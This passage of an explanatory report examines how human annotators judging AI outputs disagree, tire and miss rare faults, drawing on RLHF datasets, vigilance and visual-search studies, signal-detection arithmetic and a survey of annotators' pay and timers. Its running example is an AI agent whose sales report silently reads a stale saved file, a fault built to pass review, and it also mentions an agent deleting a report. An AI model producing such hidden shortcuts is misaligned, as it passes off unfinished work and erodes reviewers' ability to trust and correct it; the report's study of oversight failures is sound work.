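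| 2025 | Zhang and colleagues | HelpSteer2 helpfulness scores | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.389 |
| 2025 | *HumanAgencyBench* | Scoring support for human agency | Alpha, one person with the average of the others | 0.320 |
| 2026 | *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Comparing dementia-care dialogues | Fleiss' kappa | 0.52 |
| 2026 | *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* | Comparing under a strict protocol | Fleiss' kappa | 0.71 |
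| 2026 | *BLUEX v2* | Marking exam answers with a rubric | Agreement; kappa | 94.5%; 0.820 |
| 2026 | *UDHRBench* | Classing answers on human rights | Agreement; quadratic weighted kappa | 81.9%; 0.801 |
| 2026 | *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Comparing research ideas | Same verdict; no opposite winners | 44.0%; 90.0% |
| 2026 | *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* | Scoring answers | Average correlation | 0.967 |
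| 2026 | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Comparing answers to one's own questions | Self-consistency after three days | 68.0% |

### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues read samples of comparisons on which annotators had disagreed and sorted the disagreements by cause. A disagreement could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| What the annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
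|---|---|---|
| How to read an unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Whether the model should refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The samples were small, and three of the researchers who sorted the same examples agreed only moderately about the causes of the disagreements, with kappas just under 0.6. Still, it is clear enough that most of the disagreements involved style or an unclear request, and a minority involved errors.

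One of the unclear requests told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One answer introduced itself in the first person as a robust database, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are fair readings of the request. The instructions to annotators can be unclear too. When *Safe RLHF* asked for one overall preference, agreement was 61.65%. When it asked about helpfulness and safety separately, agreement was about seven percentage points higher on helpfulness and five higher on safety. Some of the original disagreement must have come from people weighing helpfulness and safety differently.

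Most of the table's middle rows concern taste. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the model produced one answer of 356 words and one of 53. Two annotators who disagree about which answer is better may both have read them carefully.

The table under-represents near-ties because Zhang and colleagues left out comparisons on which annotators had only slight preferences. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) argue that the difference in quality between two outputs largely determines how often people agree. In one of their two examples from Stiennon and colleagues' data, 22 annotators split evenly between two similar summaries of a post about a road trip. In the other, all 22 annotators preferred a clear summary of a post about dating a married man to a muddled one. Jha's analysis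 of MultiPref is evidence against this view, since specialists and other annotators disagreed about as much when the two models were close in quality as when they were far apart. But a strong model sometimes writes a weak answer, so the difference in quality between two models is a poor guide to the difference between two particular outputs.

Some labels reflect no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for annotators who had scored the same exchange more than once in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 identical repeats on which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classed 25 as answers from people with no real preference and 14 as preferences made up on the spot, which depended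 on what the annotator was thinking about at the time. For example, one annotator gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which can seem either balanced or evasive. Four more cases looked like failures of the task, including a reply that only repeated the user's prompt and was scored 47 and 1. Only one seemed to be a real but unsettled opinion.

Because Ghafouri and colleagues picked those 44 cases for being inconsistent, the proportions don't show how common each type is among labels in general. Among all pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same person scored in PRISM, about 20% differed by 15 points or more. It is also hard to tell whether an annotator had no opinion or wasn't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, which makes it less likely that carelessness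 explains all of them, but someone who passes an attention check can still skim a greeting.

In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as evidence that inconsistent annotators tend to be more lenient. Carelessness could have the same effect, since a person who scores at random averages around 50, which is too low if most of the prompts deserve higher ratings.

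Finally, one annotator may see something that the others missed. The causes in the table don't distinguish this from carelessness. If one person marks an answer down for a false statement and three don't, the disagreement is classified under errors, whether that person was observant or mistaken. Zhang and colleagues note that errors can be hard to detect and that people may weigh them differently. An objection to the stale sales report might not be classified under errors, because the manager asked only for a faster report, and a researcher could reasonably conclude that the annotators had read an unclear request differently.

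The table also can't include any fault that everyone missed, because those comparisons never produced a disagreement.

### Disagreement as information

Whether a dissenting label is an error depends partly on why a developer hired annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. If annotators extend the developer's own judgment, a label the developer would reject is a mistake. If they supply evidence, a dissenting label is one more observation and may be the best one. If they have authority to decide how the model should behave, a dissenting label is closer to a vote. The paper treats the annotators in Bai and colleagues' project as supplying evidence, because the researchers let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. It contrasts this project with that of Ouyang and colleagues, who checked whether annotators agreed with researchers.

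An experiment by Gooding and Mansoor supports keeping some disagreement in the data. They trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons of summaries: one with the highest agreement available, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range, and one sampled at random. The model trained on the balanced range was best at predicting annotators' choices on new comparisons, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. Their explanation is that comparisons on which everyone agrees tend to be easy and add little to a model's training.

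A reward model that predicts people's choices well can still be poor at detecting errors. Gooding and Mansoor also checked each reward model against expert scores of summaries. Even at its best, the model trained on the balanced range had a rank correlation of only 0.35 with factual consistency, compared with 0.75 for the model trained on high agreement. It did better on relevance and coherence. So it learned more about what makes a summary good to read and less about whether the summary is true to the source.

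Stiennon and colleagues found that dropping annotators with low agreement did not improve their reward model, and that removing low-confidence labels made it less accurate. The dissenters may have noticed things worth learning, but it may also be that noisy labels are better than fewer labels, in which case the result is not evidence that the dissenters were right.

### A lone objection and the majority vote

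Developers who collect several labels for one output usually need to combine them. Zhang and colleagues describe taking the majority as standard practice, and *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that MultiPref's official labels come from a majority vote. A majority vote works well when each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong. In Stiennon and colleagues' training comparisons, a single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common label from three annotators agreed 77% of the time. If the annotators' and researchers' errors had all been independent, the expected figure for three annotators would have been about 78%.

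A majority vote does harm when most people miss a fault, because it overrules the few who notice it. Suppose each of three annotators notices the stale figures with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. The chance that two or more notice is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%. In the other 38.4% of cases, exactly one annotator objects and the other two outvote them.

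| Chance that one annotator notices | At least one of three notices | A majority notices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 48.8% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 99.2% | 89.6% |

An annotator with a 20% chance of noticing a fault misses it 80% of the time. If the developer pays for two more such annotators and takes the majority judgment, the miss rate rises to 89.6%, so the developer spends three times as much and catches about half as many of these faults. With five annotators, the chance that at least one notices the fault rises to 67.2%, but the chance that a majority does is only 5.8%.

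In practice, annotators' chances of noticing a fault are rarely independent, because they may share the same instructions, short timer and much of their training. Suppose the 20% is an average over two equally common kinds of fault, one that each annotator notices with probability 0.4 and one that nobody ever notices. The chance that at least one of three notices a fault falls to 39.2%, and the chance that a majority does rises to 17.6%. In the extreme case, all the annotators notice the same fifth of the faults and miss the rest, so they agree perfectly and a second and third annotator add nothing under any voting rule.

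Annotators who discuss a task before submitting it are also not independent, though the discussion may improve their judgments. If one of three annotators has found the stored file, they can show it to the others, and all three will then object. But if that annotator is unsure about it and the other two are confident, the discussion may end with three approvals.

### Keeping labels and escalating objections

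Often there is no second label to combine or discuss. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues did the same to save money, but acknowledged that more labels for each comparison could help find the examples on which annotators disagree. With one label per output, an objection counts in full, but there is no way to tell which approvals a second annotator would have questioned.

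When a project collects several labels per output, it can train on the share of annotators who preferred the output rather than on the majority's choice. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) used datasets with at least two judgments per answer to make this possible. Suppose again that each annotator approves a stale report 80% of the time and a good one 95% of the time, as in the first section's table. The average share of approvals then differs by 15 percentage points. If the majority of three annotators decides, 89.6% of stale reports and 99.3% of good ones are approved, a difference of under 10 points. Keeping the individual labels therefore preserves more of the annotators' objections to stale reports, though these reports still get a high score.

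The reward model also has to be able to use the extra labels. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on every individual label, but the models still strongly favoured one answer in comparisons where annotators disagreed. Models that the team trained to predict a spread of scores for each answer were better at telling these comparisons from ones where annotators agreed.

Public datasets often omit the individual labels and disagreements that such methods need. Zhang and colleagues had to get individual labels from the datasets' creators because the public versions contained only combined labels. The public version of HelpSteer2 also left out examples with high disagreement, where a lone objection is most likely. Jha recommends keeping each annotator's labels and identity, even when the combined results look stable. In MultiPref, specialists' labels and other annotators' labels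 produced the same ranking of six models, although the two groups often disagreed about individual comparisons. A developer who only wants the ranking can ignore those disagreements, but they matter for training a reward model, which learns from each comparison.

Escalation means sending an output to another reviewer whenever any annotator objects to it. OSReward did something close to this when its senior reviewers discussed every run on which three annotators were split. Escalation can catch a fault that only one annotator noticed, but reviewers must also check many false alarms. Suppose three annotators judge 1,000 outputs, of which 20 contain a fault that each annotator notices with probability 0.2, and each annotator wrongly rejects 5% of the good outputs. A majority vote catches about 2 of the 20 faults and rejects about 7 good outputs. Escalating every objection sends about 10 of the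 faulty outputs and 140 of the good ones to another reviewer.

If the original judgments take five minutes each and a second look takes ten, the 150 second looks add 25 hours to 250. That may be worthwhile to catch five times as many faults. But a second look only works if the reviewer recognises the fault, and someone who gets fourteen false alarms for each real one may start approving flagged outputs with little scrutiny. Requiring annotators to write down their reasons would help. A reason such as "The page reads from a saved file and nothing refreshes it" takes a minute or two to confirm, whereas with a bare rejection the second reviewer has to find the fault from scratch, with perhaps the same 20% chance of success.

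## Fatigue, waning attention and rare faults

A reviewer who starts approving flagged outputs with little scrutiny may be tired, or may be alert but have learned from experience that most flags are false. People call both problems fatigue, along with at least two others, and a break would help with only some of them.

Fatigue from long work builds up over hours and goes away with rest. The vigilance decrement is the tendency to detect fewer rare signals the longer someone keeps watch, and it can begin within half an hour of a fresh start. Labelling on autopilot means repeating one label without considering each item, which a bored person can do as easily as a tired one. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and it can occur without fatigue. For example, an annotator who saw only sound reports last week may approve the stale sales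 report on Monday even when well rested.

No one can tell from a single missed fault which of these caused it, but a log of the time and order of every label can help. Tiredness should make labels worse late in the day, and a vigilance decrement should make them worse as each sitting goes on. Annotators on autopilot should give the same label many times in a row. The low-prevalence effect should vary with the share of faulty outputs, regardless of the time of day.

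### What annotation logs show

Few researchers have published such logs, and hardly any of those logs concern AI outputs. The most detailed analysis is by Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled 3,565 tweets in that language as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round they worked through seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May. Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, and the sharpest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth batch and the fifth. (The researchers used Randolph's kappa, which treats every label as equally likely by chance.)

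To check whether annotators were working on autopilot, they measured how many times in a row each one gave the same label. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, but only two of the three annotators showed a consistent increase. Those two also produced more runs of five or more labels from the fifth batch onwards, when kappa fell most.

Even the later runs are short, though. In the final dataset about 15% of tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, and labels drawn at random in those proportions would form runs averaging 1.6 tweets. The annotators' runs were slightly shorter than chance would produce at the start and slightly longer by the end. An annotator could reach an average of 1.9 without labelling on autopilot, just by favouring one label a little more, for example by calling 62% of tweets neutral, 29% negative and 9% positive.

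The annotators also sped up, from a median of about 20 seconds between labels in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. But the largest speed-up came while agreement was still high, and they spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on the rest.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three annotators labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time have similar energy and interpret borderline cases similarly. They attribute the widening gaps to the university calendar, since the fifth batch coincided with tests and deadlines and the seventh with preparation for the end of the semester.

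The three annotators labeled the same tweet within the same minute 901 times, so they may well have been sitting together and talking, even though they couldn't see each other's labels in the software. If so, their early agreement was too high, and part of the decline is a return to independent judgment. Lower agreement also doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy.

Hidden repeats give a cleaner test because they compare annotators' labels with their own earlier ones. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of antithesis from research papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels. Of 80 repeats each, one annotator kept the same label on 61 and the other on 67. The first annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was steady after the first fifth of the items. The second annotator's rate was steady within each batch but rose sharply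 between batches, from 5.6% to 10.0% of the items from 2026. The second annotator had labelled the two batches on different days, so the rise looks more like a change of standard between days than a loss of attention during a session.

*How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) reports that annotators get faster with practice early in a session, and it treats the first 25 tweets as a separate phase. It uses only the first 50 tweets from each person, partly because the data contained possible signs of fatigue. That was a reasonable precaution, but it removed the part of the session where fatigue would have mattered.

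In Du (2025), *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, fifteen professional annotators in three groups of five judged pairs of model answers. One group simply chose the better answer, one used a five-point scale, and one set sliders for how much they supported and opposed each answer. Du reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour in the first group, 0.06 in the second and 0.03 in the third, but doesn't define quality or state a margin of error. With only five people in each group, one or two who tire easily could account for the differences between the groups. If quality runs from 0 to 1, a loss of 0.08 an hour would come to 0.64 over an eight-hour day, which is hard to believe. The study is weak evidence that annotators get worse as they work, and its figures are not a reliable estimate of how quickly.

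Companies that run annotation platforms could measure fatigue much better. Any tool that enforces a task timer has to track when a task starts, and many companies already mix in gold questions, which are tasks with known answers that annotators can't tell from the rest. Plotting accuracy on those questions against hours worked would take an afternoon. Apart from Du's, published figures of this kind for AI outputs are hard to find.

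### Long spells of watching

There is so little direct evidence about annotators' attention that most of what can be said about it comes from experiments on other kinds of work. Mackworth ran the classic one after the Royal Air Force became concerned that radar operators were missing submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), participants watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in one-second steps for two hours. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Most of the decline therefore came early in a session much shorter than a working day.

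In the clock test, a double jump is over in a moment, and a participant whose mind wanders can't see it again. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with medical screening, where an image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. In annotation, the stale sales report also stays on the screen, so an annotator who drifts off for ten seconds can reread the line if the task timer allows it and they realise they drifted.

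Screening programmes offer a large test of whether the decrement carries over. In England, two readers examine each mammogram, working through the images in batches. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection*, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) had the second reader go through half the batches in the opposite order to the first. If attention declines towards the end of a batch, this should prevent both readers from being least attentive on the same images. The trial covered more than a million women, and the reversal made no significant difference to the number of cancers found. Detection also did not decline over a batch as Mackworth's results would suggest.

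A full working day does seem to reduce accuracy. In *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy*, Krupinski and colleagues (2010) tested 40 radiologists and trainees on finding fractures before and after a day of reading images. Their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852, on a scale where 1 is perfect discrimination and 0.5 is guessing. The loss is modest, but these were professionals looking for something clearly defined, so an annotator's loss on subtler faults could be larger or smaller.

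### Mental depletion and decision fatigue

A popular explanation for such declines is that willpower runs out. In *Ego Depletion* (1998), Baumeister and colleagues sat hungry students in front of fresh chocolate biscuits and told some of them to eat only radishes. These students then gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about eight minutes, while students who had eaten the chocolate lasted about nineteen. Baumeister and colleagues concluded that self-control draws on a limited supply. If so, an annotator who resists the urge to skim all morning should be less able to resist it in the afternoon.

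The effect has not replicated well. Hagger and colleagues (2016) organised a replication in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Vohs and colleagues (2021) found an effect of 0.06 across 36 laboratories. Defenders of the theory reply that the tasks in these replications may have been too mild to deplete anyone. That may be right, but it leaves little basis for predicting how an annotator will behave after a hundred comparisons.

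Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions makes later ones worse. Its best-known support comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), in which Danziger and colleagues analysed about 1,100 rulings by Israeli parole boards. Prisoners won about 65% of cases at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and the rate rose again after the judges had eaten. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) replied that the order of cases wasn't random, and that prisoners without a lawyer, who lose more often anyway, tended to come last before a break. Glöckner (2016) added that favourable rulings take longer. In his simulations, judges who avoided starting a long case just before a break produced much of the same pattern without being tired.

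*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions fixed in advance on health professionals' decisions and found no credible support for decision fatigue.

The dispute over the parole boards is also relevant to annotation logs, where the effect of task order can be mistaken for fatigue. If annotators pick the easy tasks first, or if a platform hands out harder ones later in a project, accuracy will fall over time even if nobody tires. The annotators who judged antithesis saw their items in random order, which avoids this problem, but most commercial work probably doesn't randomize the order.

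### Faults that hardly ever appear

The effect of rarity is better established. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment in which participants looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, but the participants had come to expect to find nothing.

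Some of those misses may have been accidental key presses. Someone who has answered "absent" fifty times in a row can press the same key again even though they noticed the target, and when other researchers let participants correct their last answer, the participants often did. But in Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009), which used more complex displays, participants still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers. Letting annotators reopen submitted tasks might therefore help them fix accidental answers, but not faults they never noticed.

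Signal-detection theory gives a precise account of what changes. Suppose every output leaves the annotator with some level of suspicion. For good outputs the level varies around 0, and for faulty ones it varies around a higher value called *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. *d′* is the annotator's sensitivity, or how well they can tell the two kinds apart. The annotator rejects an output when suspicion exceeds a threshold *k*, often called the criterion. Then:

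share of faults caught = Φ(*d′* − *k*)

false alarm rate = Φ(−*k*)

Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z*. With *d′* = 2, a neutral threshold is halfway between the two averages, at *k* = 1. An annotator using this threshold catches 84% of faults and raises false alarms on 16% of good outputs. Raising the threshold by one unit cuts the false alarm rate to 2.3%, but the annotator then catches only 50% of faults. The miss rate has tripled, from 16% to 50%, solely because the annotator wants more evidence before objecting, though their eyesight, knowledge and effort may be unchanged.

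A stricter threshold can look like an improvement when faults are rare. The table applies both thresholds to 1,000 outputs, 20 of them faulty.

| Annotator's policy | Faults caught, of 20 | Good outputs rejected, of 980 | Outputs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral threshold | 17 | 155 | 84.1% |
| Stricter by one unit | 10 | 22 | 96.8% |
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |

An annotator who wants to make as few mistakes as possible is right to become stricter. If *p* is the share of outputs that are faulty, the threshold with the fewest errors is:

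*k* = *d′*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d′*

The formula gives a threshold of 1 when half the outputs are faulty and 2 when about 12% are. At 2% it gives 2.95, and the annotator catches only 17% of the faults, or three or four of the 20. The formula treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. A developer would have to regard a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm to prefer the neutral threshold of 1 at a fault rate of 2%. Many developers might take that view of a serious fault, but an annotator can't know this unless somebody tells them.

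### Why a stricter threshold hides subtle faults most

Annotators don't know in advance what kind of fault an output has, so they apply roughly the same threshold to all of them. This table uses the same two thresholds as before, but the faults differ in how suspicious they look.

| Fault | *d′* | Caught at *k* = 1 | Caught at *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the report | 4 | 99.9% | 97.7% |
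| One region's total is visibly odd | 2 | 84.1% | 50.0% |
| Stale figures, and the annotator feels slightly uneasy | 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| Stale figures, and nothing seems wrong | 0 | 15.9% | 2.3% |

The stricter threshold barely reduces catches of the deleted report, but it removes nearly four in five catches of the stale report that makes an annotator slightly uneasy. In the last row, the annotator rejects the report only as often as a good one, for reasons unrelated to the stale figures. The values of *d′* are invented, but the pattern holds for any threshold that rises by one unit.

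This also distinguishes the effects of rarity from those of tiredness. A tired annotator who reads less carefully has a lower *d′*, which rest could restore, but an annotator with a strict threshold will keep missing the same faults even when rested.

There is strong evidence from visual tasks that rarity shifts the threshold without changing sensitivity. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared the same search with targets in 1–30% of displays and in 40–60%. The shift in threshold was very large for psychology (1.80 standard deviations), while the change in sensitivity was small and not statistically significant. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, possibly because some weak results went unpublished, though the researchers think real differences between the experiments are a more likely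 reason.

The pooled results also give a reason to expect a smaller effect among annotators, who are seldom told whether they got each task right. The shift was larger when participants learned after every display whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that "absent" was correct, which encourages people to say it again.

Without feedback, the effect can reverse when people sort items along a continuum. Caruso and colleagues cite a study by Levari and colleagues (2018) in which participants judged whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rarer, participants began to call more of the purple ones blue. An annotator who rarely sees a serious fault might likewise start to treat a clumsy sentence as a serious fault. With this lower threshold, the annotator would catch more of the serious faults but also flag many harmless outputs.

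### Common failures made of rare ones

Faulty AI outputs are common in many annotation projects. In the first section's example, 20 outputs in 100 were faulty, and datasets of failed agent runs consist almost entirely of them. The low-prevalence effect may still affect annotators on such projects, because a high overall fault rate can consist of many different faults, each of them rare.

Mitroff and Biggs studied this situation in *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), using data from a mobile game in which players search X-ray images of luggage. Of the 78 illegal items in the game, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these ultra-rare items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had less practice recognising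 the ultra-rare items, so their low expectation of seeing them may not explain the whole gap.

For annotators, the two explanations differ little in practice. An annotator who rejects several outputs an hour for invented facts or broken links is alert to those faults, with good reason, but not necessarily to a stale report, which may turn up once in several thousand tasks. Planting known faults among the tasks can help, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that planting targets in a search task helped mainly with targets of the same kind.

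Finding one fault can also make an annotator miss another. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* notes that radiologists who spot one abnormality can become less likely to notice others in the same image. An annotator who finds a misaligned column in the sales report has something to write in the comment box, and may stop looking for other faults.

### Looking at a fault without seeing it

People in all of these search tasks at least know what they are looking for. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on something else. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to look for small nodules in CT scans of the lungs. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report seeing it, though eye-tracking showed that most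 of them had looked directly at it.

The radiologists in Drew and colleagues' study were good at their assigned task, finding nodules in lung scans, and missing the gorilla in a scan did not make them worse at it. Similarly, annotators may check speed, tests and regional totals properly, yet look straight at the line that loads the saved file without noticing it.

In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) ran a version with written text, which is closer to annotation. They gave 90 physicians 12 minutes to read four radiology reports, describe any abnormalities and say what they would do next. One report, on a scan of the chest and abdomen, contained a sentence that didn't belong. For about half of the physicians, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 75.0% of them noticed it. For the others, it was a normal finding from an eye examination, in the middle of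 a passage about the spine, and only 21.7% of them noticed it.

The sentence about the eye examination is the better model of a subtle perverse solution because it uses the right vocabulary, reads like the sentences around it, and its error is apparent only to someone who thinks about what a chest scan can show. The true detection rate may be somewhat higher, because Kates and colleagues counted only physicians who marked or mentioned the sentence, and some may have noticed it and said nothing. Among the physicians who responded to one of the odd sentences, only one wrote that they would contact the radiology department about it, while another wrote "ha, ha, ha" in the margin with a smiley face.

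### How far reading resembles searching

Most of the research on rare targets uses pictures. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota) lists the tasks in which the effect has appeared, which involve letters scattered on a screen, road hazards, luggage, mammograms and skin lesions, among others. The list does not include reviewing prose or code. There are good reasons to expect something similar there, because the material stays in view, the reader decides when to stop, and nearly all of it is fine. Writers also overlook visible typing errors when they proofread their own work.

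Searching for a known target is easier than most annotation. Before their experiment, Kates and colleagues asked coworkers who knew about the inserted text to look for it, and the coworkers found it easily. An annotator told to "check whether the figures update" also knows what to look for, but one who has to decide whether a report is good has no particular target in mind.

The fault may also be an omission. The stale report's fault is a missing line of code, which an annotator can find only by asking what should happen when a new sale comes in. Visual search experiments provide little evidence of how often people ask themselves such questions, and an annotator's *d′* for this fault depends largely on whether they do.

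Annotation is also slower. Participants in a search experiment may see hundreds of displays in an hour, while an annotator might finish 60 tasks in a day. If 2% of outputs are faulty, that is an average of 1.2 faults a day, with none on about 30% of days. Annotators without feedback must judge how common faults are from the ones they notice. Those who miss most of the subtle faults will conclude that such faults hardly exist, which could make them even more reluctant to report them. They could also react as Levari's participants did and begin to object to milder and milder problems.

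Comparisons avoid part of the problem because they involve no threshold for rejection, so the choice shouldn't depend on how rare faults are. If one report is honest and the other stale, and the annotator picks whichever looks less suspicious, the chance of choosing the honest one is Φ(*d′*/√2), which is 92% when *d′* is 2 and 64% when it is 0.5. But annotators rarely choose on suspicion alone, and slight unease about a report may matter less to them than the two seconds that report saves.

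## How pay, timers and penalties shape the work

An annotator who feels slightly uneasy about an output has to decide whether to check it further, which takes time. Some pay schemes compensate annotators for that time, while others leave some or all of it unpaid.

### What a careful check earns

Suppose a company pays $15 an hour and allots five minutes to a task, so each task is worth $1.25. An annotator who tries the stale sales report, adds up the regional totals, reads the code and enters a test sale needs 12 minutes. The table shows hourly earnings under four schemes for that annotator, for someone who skims for two minutes and for someone who takes exactly five, assuming another task is always waiting.

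| Scheme | 2-minute skim | 5 minutes | 12-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay with no cap | $15.00 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| $1.25 per task | $37.50 | $15.00 | $6.25 |
| Hourly pay, capped at five minutes a task | $15.00 | $15.00 | $6.25 |
| Hourly pay, nothing for a task that overruns | $15.00 | $15.00 | $0 |

Hourly pay lets careful annotators take their time without losing income, but it gives bored ones no reason to be careful, so companies tend to add targets. A woman who worked for Sama in Nairobi on Meta's AI systems, for about $230 a month, told Arends that Meta's software tracked everything from bathroom breaks to daily productivity. Kings Korodi, who co-founded a group that organises such workers, told Arends that productivity metrics and accuracy scores affect workers' pace, income and chances of keeping the job. Meta and Sama did not respond to Arends. A daily target puts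 a salaried annotator under much the same pressure as one paid by the task.

Pay per task rewards annotators for producing more labels. A cap removes the profit from skimming, but a careful annotator still loses more than half the hourly rate. An accuracy bonus could make up the loss, but it would have to add $1.75 to a $1.25 task, and the company can pay it only for answers it can recognise as right.

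Annotators don't have to check everything this carefully. Under the cap, someone who spends five minutes on each of nine tasks and 12 minutes on the tenth still earns $13.16 an hour. Following up one doubt means working seven minutes unpaid, a loss of $1.75 that many people would accept out of pride in their work.

Fear of removal gives annotators little reason to make the check. Suppose the doubt is right half the time, the company rechecks one task in 50, and the rechecker notices this kind of fault one time in five. Approving the report would then get the annotator into trouble one time in 500. The check would pay for itself only if that trouble cost the annotator at least $875, about two weeks' wages at 29 hours a week and $15 an hour. Losing the job could cost that much, but a person can reasonably ignore a risk of 1 in 500. Rejecting the report is also risky, because a reviewer who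 misses the stale figures may mark down the annotator who noticed them.

### What 160 US annotators reported

The fullest information on actual working terms comes from a survey that AWU-CWA and TechEquity ran between April and July 2025. They tested the questions on members of the Alphabet Workers Union, then posted the survey on social media and shared it through worker networks. They also interviewed 15 of the 160 respondents for about an hour each. Respondents volunteered, and the union campaigns for better conditions, so the percentages may not hold for US annotators in general. But the respondents worked for 28 different vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, so the problems are not limited to one company.

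Median pay was $15 an hour among the 137 people whose wages the survey counted. Part-time employees, the largest group, had a median of $14.60, full-time employees $21.00 and independent contractors $20.50. These rates don't account for time spent waiting for tasks. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers, 26% spent more than eight, and only 30% said they were paid for it. A person who works 29 hours at $15 and waits eight hours unpaid averages $11.76 an hour over all 37.

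Timers applied to 69% of respondents, and more than half of those said they often had too little time to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally because of the timer, and 33% did so every week. Skipping a task avoids guessing at it, but if careful annotators skip the long tasks, those tasks go to whoever is willing to finish them in time.

A Telus worker said that an annotator might get five minutes to check a three-hour YouTube video for rule violations, and would be paid for only those five minutes even if the check took ten. A former Outlier worker described having five minutes to read, grade and comment on essay-length answers, and other tasks that expired after an hour and paid nothing. Time limits on ordinary reviewing like this encourage annotators to miss problems. On another project, the Outlier worker had two hours to provoke a model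 into misbehaving and earned nothing if it didn't. Those terms encourage false alarms, because an annotator with ten minutes left would have good reason to call a borderline answer a failure.

Thirty-one percent of respondents said they had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. Asked about the standards for staying in good standing, 14% thought they were completely clear, 50% somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. The former Outlier worker, a business expert, recalled that a reviewer without that expertise marked their work down. Managers discouraged appeals and advised doing more good tasks to raise the average, which is sensible for someone who wants to keep the job but leaves the reviewer's mistake in the data.

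AWU-CWA and TechEquity say that 87% of respondents regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training. The breakdown by frequency is less dramatic.

| How often such tasks arrive | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Several times a day | 20% |
| Several times a week | 26% |
| At least once a month | 37% |
| Never | 13% |

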